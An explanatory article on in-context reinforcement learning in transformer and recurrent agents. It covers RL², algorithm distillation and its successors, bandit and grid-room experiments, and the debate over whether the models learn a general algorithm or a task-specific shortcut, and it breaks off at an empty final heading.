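# In-context reinforcement learning and fast adaptation in transformer agents

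## Learning from trial and error without changing the weights

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a neural network improves at a task through trial and error while its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, stay fixed. Whatever the network learns about the new task is held in its context, the record of observations, actions and rewards that it can read when choosing its next action. Researchers have reported such improvement in toy gambling problems, simulated 3D worlds, robot controllers and language-model agents, but they disagree about the computation behind it. A score that rises from one attempt to the next could come from a general learning procedure or from something much simpler.

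### Rewards, policies and the cost of finding out

Reinforcement learning is learning to act from rewards. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a racing game as their example. The state is the situation the driver is in: the track as it appears on screen, the car's speed, the time since the start. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking. The reward is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and the return is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

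$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the racing game it has to be below 1, because otherwise a slow finish would earn the same return as a fast one. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

An agent that starts out ignorant also has to gather information. The standard toy example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") that each pay out with their own unknown probability. Pulling the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation, and pulling another to learn more about it is called exploration. Exploration usually lowers the expected payout now but may raise it later.

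Here, a task is one environment with one goal and one set of rules, such as a bandit with particular payout rates. An episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to end, so in a bandit it is a single pull. A learning history is the ordered record of all of a learner's episodes on one task, from its first unskilled attempts to competent performance.

In ordinary deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. An algorithm repeatedly estimates how a small change in each weight would have affected the return and adjusts the weights accordingly. This is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) point out in *RL²* that the best Atari results of the mid-2010s took tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, whereas a human player needed two hours. Training also had to start over for each new game.

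In-context reinforcement learning gives the policy a second input, the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$, the probability of action $a$ given the state $s$ and the context $C$, with weights $\theta$. During adaptation, $\theta$ stays fixed while $C$ grows, so the same state can lead to a different action on the tenth attempt than on the first.

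A transformer reads its context through attention, with each past step represented as a vector of numbers. To process the current step, the network computes a search query, scores every earlier step by how well it matches, and adds up the contents of those steps in proportion to their scores. Several layers of attention let the network combine, for example, all the rewards that followed a particular action anywhere in the context. A recurrent network, the older design, compresses everything it has seen into a hidden state of fixed size, which it rewrites at every step, so it cannot look up earlier steps directly.

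### How training can produce a learner

This approach began with recurrent networks. In late 2016, two groups separately described nearly the same method. One was Duan's group at Berkeley and OpenAI, and the other was Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The method is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly.

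In RL², training proceeds in series. The training program draws a task at random, lets the agent play a fixed number of episodes on it, then draws another task. At every step the network receives the new observation along with its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next within a series and resets when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the "slow" one, adjusts the weights to maximise reward over the whole series. (Duan and colleagues call a series a "trial" and Wang and colleagues call it an "episode", which has confused many readers since.)

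Two-armed bandits show why this training produces a learner. Suppose the left arm is better in half of the tasks. At the first pull, the hidden state is blank and nothing in the input distinguishes one task from another, so no choice of weights beats chance. After that pull, the hidden state can differ between tasks because the rewards differed, while the weights are the same in every task. Any reward beyond what a fixed habit would earn must therefore come through the hidden state. Weight changes that store rewards in the hidden state and let it influence later pulls increase the total reward, so the slow algorithm reinforces them.

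Exploration is worthwhile because training counts reward over the whole series. A pull that earns nothing but reveals the better arm gets credit for raising every later reward, whereas scoring each pull by itself would treat it as a loss. Resetting the hidden state between tasks prevents the network from carrying over the last task's answer. After enough training, the weights encode a procedure for updating a memory and acting on it. The updates occur in the network's activations, its momentary internal values.

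The best policy for a random bandit has to depend on past rewards, so a competent optimiser ought to find one that does. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues from theory that training on tasks sampled from a family minimises the average loss over that family, so the resulting strategies are near-optimal for it "by construction". It adds that a slow learner with enough data and computation can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure". Since we should expect scores to rise after such training, a rising score is little evidence of which procedure the network acquired.

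The early results were good. On bandits with 5 arms and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues report an average total reward of 6.7, against 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The slow algorithm that trained the network seems to have been the bottleneck, because the same architecture matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it. The group also tested the agent in small mazes with a first-person view and a hidden target that stayed in the same place for a whole series of episodes. In mazes not used for training, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Later episodes brought no further improvement (the average rose to about 43), and the agent sometimes lost track of the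 target and searched for it again.

Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights for testing. As a control, they removed the reward from its input, and performance on every bandit fell to chance. One bandit had eleven arms. Nine gave a reward of 1, a target arm gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount encoding which arm was the target. The trained agent pulled the low-reward eleventh arm once, then switched to the target and stayed there. This exploration strategy is optimal for that bandit but would be useless in any bandit without an arm that identifies the target.

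Learning without changing the weights has a biological parallel. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which animals did a task where the choice that was rewarded kept reversing. Learning across sessions relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on recurrent activity there.

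Some later work applied this method to transformers, at the largest scale in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Other work replaced the slow reinforcement learning with imitation. Algorithm distillation, for example, trains a transformer on the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm.

### Trial and error or copying

A fixed network can also do well on a new task because its context already contains the solution. Moeini and colleagues describe methods that prepend an expert's demonstration for the network to imitate. These methods need an expert at test time and tend to do badly when the context holds mediocre play. A network's record of its own attempts is mostly mediocre play, so to learn from it, the network has to use the rewards to work out which actions to repeat and which to drop.

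Tampering with the rewards is therefore a quick way to check whether a model is learning from them. The performance of Wang's networks collapsed without rewards, but language models can behave quite differently. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that flipping, randomising or deleting the rewards in the context left the models' improvement almost unchanged, which looks much more like copying than reinforcement learning.

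### Three readings of a rising score

If the network does use its rewards, its improvement still has three possible explanations. It may be running a general learning algorithm that would also work on tasks unlike its training tasks. It may instead be doing task inference, where it identifies which task from a familiar family it faces and acts accordingly. Moeini and colleagues mention this as one hypothesis for why the early recurrent systems did well only close to their training tasks. Or it may be applying a narrow rule, or recalling stored behaviour, that fits only its training family.

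The clearest demonstration that one architecture can learn to solve tasks in different ways comes from supervised learning. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. They then varied only the number of tasks used to train a transformer. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from examples in its context. With more tasks, it did gain from examples, but only on tasks it had trained on. With at least 8,192 tasks in their setup, examples also helped it on new scramblings and even on pictures of clothing.

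Shortcuts are harder to spot in reinforcement learning because even a very crude rule can improve with experience. In one family of two-armed bandits from Wang and colleagues' experiments, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent does not know which is which. Here are three programs for this task.

The counting program tallies wins and losses for each arm, starting from one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, and pulls the arm with the higher estimated chance of winning. It is crude and does not explore deliberately, but it works on many kinds of bandits. The inference program assumes that only two tasks exist, "left is good" and "right is good". A win on the left or a loss on the right multiplies the odds of "left is good" by 9, the opposite results divide them by 9, and the program pulls whichever arm the odds favour. Both programs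 break ties at random. The last program, called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats the previous pull if it won and switches arms if it lost.

| Program | What it stores | Expected reward, pulls 1 to 4 | Long-run share of pulls on the better arm if the arms pay 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Wins and losses per arm | 0.50, 0.82, 0.82, 0.88 | Nearly all, in most runs |
| Inference | The odds between two tasks | 0.50, 0.82, 0.82, 0.88 | 67% |
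| Win-stay, lose-shift | The last pull and its result | 0.50, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 56% |

For three pulls the scores are identical. At the fourth, win-stay, lose-shift drops behind, and the other two are still level.

### Telling them apart

One way to separate them is to change the task, as the last column shows. When both arms pay badly, the inference program finds evidence against whichever arm it pulls, so it alternates forever between two false hypotheses. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in real networks. Training on linked arms, where one arm's payout rate fixes the other's, hurt performance on bandits with independent arms. Yet networks trained only on the 0.9/0.1 family did well across the whole range of linked payouts, so they had not merely stored two cases. How well a test separates the two explanations depends heavily on how unfamiliar the test is. Held-out tasks,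 which are not used in training, often come from the same generator as the training tasks, and good task inference will then pass too.

Another test is to give the agent a history instead of letting it collect one. Win-stay, lose-shift goes right if the left arm has paid twice and then failed once, but stays left if the failure came first. The other two programs go left in both cases because they ignore order. A history with one win on the left arm and four wins and two losses on the right separates those two. The counting program estimates 0.67 for the left and 0.63 for the right, so it goes left, while the inference program has odds of 9 to 1 for the right. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this type on transformers trained for bandits. They found that reordering or replacing the rewards, while keeping each arm's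 totals the same or nearly so, changed the choices even of models whose scores closely tracked a standard Bayesian method.

However, behaviour is limited evidence of how an agent makes its choices. In a two-step choice task borrowed from neuroscience, Wang's agent showed the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning with an internal model. Wang and colleagues suspected that the agent was not planning in this way, because a simpler learner with a suitable representation of the state produces the same pattern.

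The remaining approach is to look inside the network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this for recurrent networks trained on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs every possible task by its probability and acts to maximize expected reward. When the arms are independent and each pull either succeeds or fails, it only needs to store the number of successes and failures for each arm. The researchers fitted mappings in both directions between that agent's states and the network's hidden states, and found that acting from the translated states earned very nearly the same reward. The match between the states alone was weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well. For transformers, *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs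 that they can carry out temporal-difference updates, a textbook method for correcting estimates of future reward, within a single pass through the network.

Mikulik's case also makes it harder to distinguish task inference from a learned algorithm. When the training family includes every pair of payout rates, perfect task inference requires the same four counts that a general-purpose bandit learner would keep. Task inference is a real limitation when the family is narrow. As the family widens, it gets harder to say what a learned algorithm would do differently, and for bandits this simple there may be no difference.

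## Algorithm distillation: training a transformer on learning histories

RL² trains a network to collect reward, whereas Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer only to imitate another agent as it learned. Imitation had already produced transformers that could play many games, but those models did not get better with practice. Gato, an earlier DeepMind agent of this kind, needed an expert's demonstration to take on a new task. Laskin's group attributed the lack of improvement to the training data, which either came from fully trained experts and so contained no learning, or was given to the model in contexts too short to show any progress.

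### The method

The researchers first collected training data. They picked a task at random, trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on it from scratch until it mastered the task, and saved every observation, action and reward in order. They then repeated the process with a new learner on another task, eventually collecting 2,000 learning histories for a set of small grid rooms and 4,000 for a 3D water maze.

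The transformer trains on stretches cut from these histories, each several episodes long. At every step it has to predict the action that the source algorithm took. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ numbers the histories, $t$ numbers the steps in each, $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action that the source algorithm chose, and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of everything before it (in practice, as much of it as fits in the context). If the model gave the actual action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Rewards enter only as part of the record. Nothing in the loss favours actions that earn reward, so any preference for them has to come from the behaviour of the source algorithm.

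To test the model, the researchers freeze its weights and put it into a new task with an empty context. The model assigns a probability to each possible action and samples one. The action is added to the context, along with the observation and reward that the environment returns. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The researchers never give the model a demonstration. The model was very small even for 2022, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers.

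### Why copying a learner can produce learning

Suppose a stretch of history shows a learner heading for the upper right corner of a room slightly more reliably in each episode. A model that predicts a further small improvement will predict the next episode slightly more accurately than one that predicts no change. To predict well, the model has to infer the learner's current skill and how it is about to change. A context much shorter than an episode would not show this trend. At test time, the context holds the model's own play. The model predicts the actions of a slightly better learner, and those actions then enter the context, so the improvements build on each other.

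It is less clear how much of a trend a few episodes can show. In one experiment, the source algorithm played 2,000 episodes per task, so four consecutive episodes hardly differ. They do show where the learner is heading and how competent it already is.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfectly trained model would do. Write $x$ for the context, $M$ for a task and $\phi$ for the source algorithm. The best possible prediction is

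$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \sum_M P_\phi(M \mid x)\, P_\phi(a \mid x, M)$$

Ma and colleagues read this as task inference, followed by whatever the source algorithm would do in the inferred task.

Task inference matters only when the context omits part of the learner's experience. A learner has no information about its task beyond that experience, so if $x$ contains all of it, the source algorithm's next action has the same probability whichever task produced $x$. Because the weights $P_\phi(M \mid x)$ sum to one, the formula then reduces to the source algorithm. In the grid rooms, nearly all of the experience was missing. The context held a few recent episodes and omitted the hundreds of earlier ones that had shaped the learner's weights. The source algorithm, A3C, also ran 100 copies of an agent ("actors") in parallel and pooled their experience to update one set of weights. Each saved history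 covered a single actor, so it omitted most of the experience behind that actor's improvement.

An imitator cannot redo updates from data it does not have, but it can still guess the task from the behaviour. It is therefore likely to act much like the source algorithm when a whole history fits into the context, as in a short bandit, and to rely more on task inference in the rooms.

### A bandit that switches sides

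The bandit had 10 arms and 100 pulls, and the source algorithm was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a classical method that adds an exploration bonus to each arm's average payout so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Ma and colleagues use for their own bandits, the total is

$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}$$

with $\hat\mu_a$ the average payout of arm $a$ and $N_a$ the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. The bonus shrinks as an arm becomes familiar.

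During training, the rewarding arms were odd-numbered in 95 per cent of cases. Laskin and colleagues reversed this for the test, making the rewarding arms even-numbered equally often. Both the distilled transformer and RL² learned reliably on bandits like those in training. On the reversed bandits, only the distilled transformer did, and it scored nearly as well as UCB.

UCB treats odd and even arms alike, and a good copy of it would too. RL² trains a network to maximise reward, and during training a network earned more reward by concentrating on odd arms. The result therefore rules out a fixed habit of pulling odd arms. It is weaker evidence against task inference, because tasks that favoured even arms did occur in training. A program that inferred the task would start with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "odd", which is wrong here, but if each informative pull shifted the odds by a factor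 of 9, two would be enough to make "even" more likely.

### Dark rooms and a water maze

In the other environments, the agent has to find a hidden location. In Dark Room it starts in the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and can step in four directions or stay put. It observes only its own coordinates, so it can locate the goal only from the reward of 1 it receives each time it gets there. An episode lasts 20 steps. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode.

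In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts at a random square and has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1. The key and door can each be in any of 81 squares, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. Training used fewer than 2,000 of them. Watermaze is a 3D version of a classic experiment in which a rodent searches a pool for a hidden platform. The agent receives a first-person colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, with patterned walls for orientation, and the platform can be anywhere in the maze. The source algorithm for Watermaze was DQN with 16 parallel actors. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action.

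| Environment | Hidden locations | Possible tasks | Final score compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | One goal | 81 | Level |
| Dark Room (Hard) | One goal | 289 | Level |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Key, then door | 6,561 | Level |
| Watermaze | One platform | Unlimited | Within 13% |

Each result averages 100 runs, from five trained models with 20 test runs each. The runs lasted 1,000 episodes in the rooms and 160 in Watermaze. Laskin and colleagues treated RL², trained for a billion steps, as a rough upper bound because it could interact with the environment during training and their transformer could not. Ma and colleagues later repeated the method in Dark Room, keeping about a tenth of the goals entirely out of training. The transformer again improved on those goals.

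The group's main control, called expert distillation, used the same architecture and the same long contexts but was trained only on expert play. During the test, its scores stayed flat or got worse in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze, and improved slightly in Key-to-Door. Laskin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the random starts, which sometimes put the agent near the key. They argue that the control generally failed because an agent in a new task has to begin by searching, and expert play contains no examples of searching.

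### How much context and how many tasks

Laskin and colleagues also varied the length of the context. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about one episode long, which means it still holds most of the previous attempt when a new one begins. Near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. The test environment was Dark Room according to the paper's text, but Key-to-Door according to the plot's caption.

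The number of training tasks mattered just as much. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. This resembles the scrambled-digit results from Kirsch's group, where a transformer trained on few tasks memorised them. The Key-to-Door result may also have a simpler cause. Eighteen tasks contain at most 36 different key and door squares, fewer than half the room, so a model trained on them has had little practice at walking to most squares.

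In another test, the researchers prompted the models with the source algorithm's play on a held-out Dark Room task, ranging from near-random to near-expert. The expert-trained model roughly maintained the level of play in the prompt. The distilled model improved on every prompt until it played almost perfectly, and it did so faster when the prompt showed better play.

The architecture seems to matter less. A recurrent network trained on the same histories also learned in context on Key-to-Door, though it consistently did worse than the transformer.

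### Why it learns faster than its source

The distilled transformer needed far fewer episodes than the algorithm it imitated, although the source algorithm's final performance was slightly better. Much of the difference in episodes comes from how they are counted. If 100 actors together need 100,000 episodes to master a task, each actor's saved history shows the task being mastered in 1,000. A transformer that imitates one of these histories learns at the same pace with only one actor, so it needs about 1,000 episodes in total.

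The transformer still learned much faster than its source algorithm when the source used a single actor. Laskin and colleagues ran a one-actor version of A3C on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and trained the transformer on only every tenth episode.

Deleting nine episodes out of ten removes most of the experience on which the source algorithm's updates depended, so a model that had to reproduce those updates from its context would be expected to perform worse. A model that needs to observe the key and the door only once each can do without most of the missing episodes. A3C starts each task with random weights and no information that there is a fixed square worth finding, whereas the transformer has been trained on about two thousand examples of that pattern. The speed-up therefore seems to come more from knowledge of the task family than from a better general-purpose learning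 algorithm.

The short context probably also helps, because it shows how good recent play was but not how long the run has lasted. A lucky episode or two looks like the record of a learner late in training, which would likely continue with competent play.

### Sam Marks's objection

Many readers took the result as a sign that a transformer had learned to run its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, which some safety researchers had worried about for years. Soon after the paper came out, the researcher Sam Marks argued that they had misread it. People seemed to imagine a model that trains on many different Atari games and then learns a new one from scratch. Marks pointed out that the actual tasks were very simple and almost identical to each other and to the test tasks. Two Dark Room tasks differ only in which square gives the reward, so they count as different only under a very narrow definition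 of "task".

A much simpler program can handle tasks like these. If the context contains an episode that ended with a reward, the program goes to where the agent was at the end of that episode. Otherwise, it wanders. Marks strongly suspected that the Dark Room agents had learned basically this program, with a few refinements, such as playing only as well as the learner in the context seems to play, and perhaps trying a different part of the room after a failed episode.

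This rule can work well in the 9 by 9 room, where the goal is at most 8 steps from the start and 4.4 on average. Before the first reward, a purely random walker visits ten or eleven different squares in 20 steps, most of them near the centre, so it finds a randomly placed goal in roughly one episode out of eight. It could take dozens of episodes to find a goal in a corner, but the test lasts 1,000 episodes. A systematic searcher would be much quicker. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, arranged like a pinwheel, and the searcher can cover one block in exactly 20 steps. It therefore finds any goal within four episodes, and a four-episode context is just long enough to keep track of which blocks it has ruled out.

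After the first reward, an agent following the rule goes straight to the goal and stays there. If every step on the goal is rewarded, the agent scores 13 points per episode for a corner goal and about 16.5 on average. These are the highest scores possible for an agent that starts in the centre. Each successful episode adds new rewards to the context, so the rule keeps working long after the first success has dropped out.

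This program's scores would start low, climb and level off at the optimum. The climb would be a sudden jump in a single run, but it would look smooth in an average over 100 runs because the goal turns up at different times. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published averages whether individual runs improved suddenly or gradually. The prompting test does not help much either, because a better prompt is more likely to contain a reward for the program to return to.

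### The rule in the other environments

Marks thought the same complaint applied to the rest of the paper. For Key-to-Door, the rule only needs to be extended slightly, to go to where the first reward came and then to where the second came. The longest possible route, from one corner to the opposite one and back, takes 32 of the 50 steps, so once both places are in the context, the extended rule collects the full reward in every episode. With 6,561 combinations, a model can't get by on memorised tasks, but it doesn't need to if it can remember two squares and walk to them.

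Watermaze, which one early reply to Marks brought up, is harder in a different way. The agent has no coordinates and has to recognise the place from images of the walls, which is an achievement for a model trained only to predict actions. Once it has found the place, it has to do the same thing with it as in Dark Room.

The objection fits the bandit results least well. In a bandit, Marks's rule amounts to returning to the arm that paid last, which is close to win-stay, lose-shift. If payouts are random, as they were in the similar RL² bandits, such a rule keeps leaving the best arm and should not come close to UCB over 100 pulls. The transformer did come close, which suggests that it had learned to keep some sort of running score for each arm. The bandit is also the only environment where the context could hold a learner's whole experience. But the bandit model was a separate network trained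 on separate data, so its success is little evidence of what the Dark Room model computed.

Even in bandits, the copy of UCB can be fragile. Ma and colleagues trained transformers on histories with 50 pulls, then 50 meaningless steps without reward, then 50 more pulls. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. A model with a 50-step context no longer had the first 50 pulls in its context after the interruption, so it had to explore again. Training reduced the regret of a model with a 300-step context from about 33 to 6.9. But this model did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, even though the early pulls were still in its context. UCB keeps its tallies through an interruption of any length. The cause may be that the transformer learned a separate code for each position in the context and had never trained on the later positions.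 Whatever the cause, the model's behavior depended on the layout of its training data, unlike UCB's.

### What the expert baseline can and cannot settle

The expert-trained model's failure might seem to count against Marks, because if a simple rule is enough, a model with the same architecture and context would be expected to learn it.

Marks answered that expert data does not teach a model to use the rewards, because every expert episode ends with one and the model never sees a failure that calls for a different response. He guessed that the expert-trained agent picks a goal position from its training and keeps walking there, whether or not it receives a reward. He agreed with Laskin's group that this agent fails to explore, but he thought that the distilled agent's exploration amounted to acting like an incompetent learner when it is uncertain what to do.

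Both accounts predict the group's measured scores, so the baseline result is no evidence for one over the other. It does show that long contexts are not enough and that the training data has to include something other than success. The data does not appear to need real learning, however. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023), agents trained on histories made by adding noise to a policy also adapted to unseen goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door. No learner produced those histories, so there was no reinforcement-learning algorithm to distil, which supports Marks's view of the rooms.

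### The result that would change his mind

Marks said that if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn a substantially different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, he would take that as strong evidence that it had learned a fairly general algorithm. Laskin's group had two environments that would have allowed something close to this test, but they trained a separate model for each.

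Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) made the closest later attempt in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. They tested their agents on control problems entirely different from the training tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run. This appears to be the kind of transfer Marks had asked for.

A commenter offered this work as a counterexample to Byrnes's (2026) essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, which is sceptical of the whole approach. The commenter explained that the group trained on the learning histories of a single task, disguised in many ways by randomly mixing the observations and shuffling the actions. Byrnes found the transfer curves hard to interpret and the conventional learner in the comparison suspiciously weak. He also objected to a plot in which the transformer improved faster than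 its source. He argued that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, and then needs only two, has learned how to beat that boss, not how to learn. The commenter stopped defending that plot and became less confident in the transfer results, but was still inclined to believe them.

The same commenter's other example was OmniRL, a transformer trained on a huge number of randomly generated environments with discrete states and actions. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL learns from histories produced by many types of policies and adapts purely through its context, but it depends on this massive specialised training and cannot handle continuous control. The commenter reported that it adapts to established benchmark tasks that its generator did not produce, but does not beat a decent conventional learner on them. OmniRL is probably the better answer to the complaint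 that the training tasks are all alike. But with such varied training tasks, it is hard to tell whether the model is identifying a task or learning it from scratch, as it was with simple bandits.

More generally, Byrnes thinks it hopeless for a network with fixed weights to reproduce in its activations everything a real learning algorithm does, since such an algorithm may change its weights over millions of steps, with later changes building on earlier ones. One commenter put this in terms of depth, saying that a single pass through a transformer can carry out only about as many successive updates as it has layers, however long the context. Others replied that a language model can get around this limit by writing notes to itself and reading them back. The agents trained by Laskin's group can write back only their actions, and each action in Dark Room is one of five moves, so they have very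 little room for notes.

Byrnes also proposed a cleaner test than transfer to new tasks. The training histories would end long before the source algorithm had finished learning, and the test would be whether the transformer improves beyond the best play in those histories, as the source algorithm would have done if left running. The original experiments cannot show this because their source algorithms ran until they had mastered each task. The noise-distillation agents provide partial evidence, since they outperformed the suboptimal policies behind their training data. But in a room with one hidden goal, Marks's rule could also outperform a suboptimal policy, so the test would have to use a task in which better play takes more than going back to where the reward was.

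## Successors to algorithm distillation: changing what the model imitates

A transformer trained to imitate a learner also copies the learner's faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) traces one of these faults, slow improvement, to gradual updates. Gradient descent changes a policy in small steps, and PPO, a widely used source algorithm, deliberately limits the size of each change. A learner that has just found the goal may need many more episodes before it reaches it reliably, and a transformer that imitates the learner faithfully reproduces this delay. Algorithm distillation also needs learning histories from hundreds or thousands of separately trained agents. Most of each history does not fit in the transformer's context, because the computation required grows with the square of the context length.

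Some later groups kept the imitation loss and changed the data or the memory. Others changed what the network has to predict.

### Histories without a learner

*Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes filtering the collected histories before training and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues went further in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* and generated synthetic histories. In the grid rooms, they started with a policy that had access to the goal's location. At each step it took a random action with probability ε and otherwise followed its route to the goal. ε started at 1 and decreased after every action until it reached 0, so the resulting history resembles that of an agent gradually learning the task.

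The group also made deliberately poor histories by never letting ε reach 0. Even the best play in these earned only 40 or 50 per cent of the optimum, yet the transformers did much better on held-out goals. They averaged 14.08 points per episode in Dark Room against the demonstrator's 6.36, 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door, and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze. Part of the gain may come from denoising. A policy that heads for the goal half the time and otherwise moves at random still picks the right direction more often than any other, so a model that favours the most likely move will score higher than the demonstrator.

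The method depends on the demonstrator's skill and on the pace of the artificial improvement. When the Key-to-Door demonstrator averaged only 0.6 of the 2 available rewards, it rarely reached the door, and the transformer struggled to learn that part of the task. Results were best when the improvement was spread over 2,000 episodes per goal and got worse with 4,000 or 10,000, probably because a single context then shows too little change.

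Noise distillation makes it unusually easy to work out what a good imitator has to compute. An ordinary learner has access only to its own experience, so the formula from Ma and colleagues no longer involves task inference once the context holds the complete record. Zisman's demonstrator had access to the goal from the start, so the best prediction of its next move requires inferring where the goal probably is and how noisy the demonstrator currently is, however long the context gets. This task inference is enough for the tests, which used new goals in the same environments.

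### Adding a model of the environment

Son and his co-authors kept the imitation loss and added a second one. Given the context and a proposed action, the same transformer must also predict the reward, the next observation and the total reward to the end of the episode:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}}$$

The consequences of an action do not depend on how slowly the source algorithm learned, so these predictions need not inherit its delays. At test time the agent uses them to plan. In Dark Room it predicts the outcomes of sequences of up to eight moves, keeping the ten most promising at each stage, then takes the first move of the best sequence and plans again. An agent trained to make the extra predictions but run without planning did about as well as ordinary imitators, so the gain comes from the planning.

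The main tests used Meta-World, a suite of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. In its ML1 setting, a model is trained and tested on one type of task, with the objects in different places. Planning raised the average success rate from 75 to 80 per cent for a transformer that chooses high-level decisions, each guiding several actions. For plain algorithm distillation, planning raised the average from 68 to 69 per cent, but success rates on some tasks changed much more. Assembly rose from 0 to 28 per cent, while pulling a coffee mug fell from 88 to 42 per cent.

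ML10 is harder, with ten types of task for training and five other types for testing. The high-level transformer reached 46.9 per cent with planning and 36.7 without. This is a real gain on tasks unlike those in training, but it may be due to the planner. Meta-World's rewards guide the arm towards the goal, and in this suite the agent looks only one step ahead, sampling ten actions and taking the one with the best prediction. Son and colleagues wrote that rule by hand, and it makes progress on almost any task with such rewards. The network's reward predictions carried over to new tasks, which is a different achievement from learning a better algorithm.

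### Remembering more of the history

Ma and colleagues kept the same training signal but changed the memory. Their recurrent version of algorithm distillation keeps only the latest steps in full, at most 25 in Dark Room, which is little more than one episode. When the memory for these steps is full, a second transformer condenses them and the previous summary into a fixed number of vectors. A learned gate controls how much of the old summary to overwrite. The policy then predicts the source algorithm's actions from the summary and the recent steps.

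The most informative test was the interrupted bandit. A long-context transformer trained with interruptions of 50 meaningless steps did badly when they lasted 100 or 200. The recurrent model, trained on the same histories, consistently matched UCB at both lengths and used about 16 per cent as much computation per action. The bandits came from the usual generator, but the longer interruptions were new. The recurrent model seems to have learned to keep something like UCB's tallies and to leave them unchanged during uninformative steps. This is decent evidence that it learned an algorithm, at least for bandits. It also outscored ordinary algorithm distillation on held-out grid rooms, but a model can solve those tests by task inference as easily as before.

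Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose compute grows linearly with sequence length. This let them fit whole learning histories into the context, after keeping only every fourth, eighth or tenth episode. The four environments were a robot arm reaching for a hidden target, another pushing an object to an unknown place, a "half-cheetah" that must run at an unknown speed, and a four-legged "ant" that must run in an unknown direction. Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on all four, narrowly for the reaching arm and the cheetah and more clearly for the other two. The test tasks all gave the same bodies new goals.

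Longer contexts did not always help. The reaching arm learned more efficiently with a short context, while the cheetah learned properly only when the context held its entire thinned history. A few rewards at different speeds should be enough to identify the cheetah's target speed, so the model may also need information about how far the learner has progressed, which is clear only from the full history. In the pushing task, models with short contexts almost solved new goals on the first attempt, so little of their success can be due to trial and error.

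### Predicting value instead of actions

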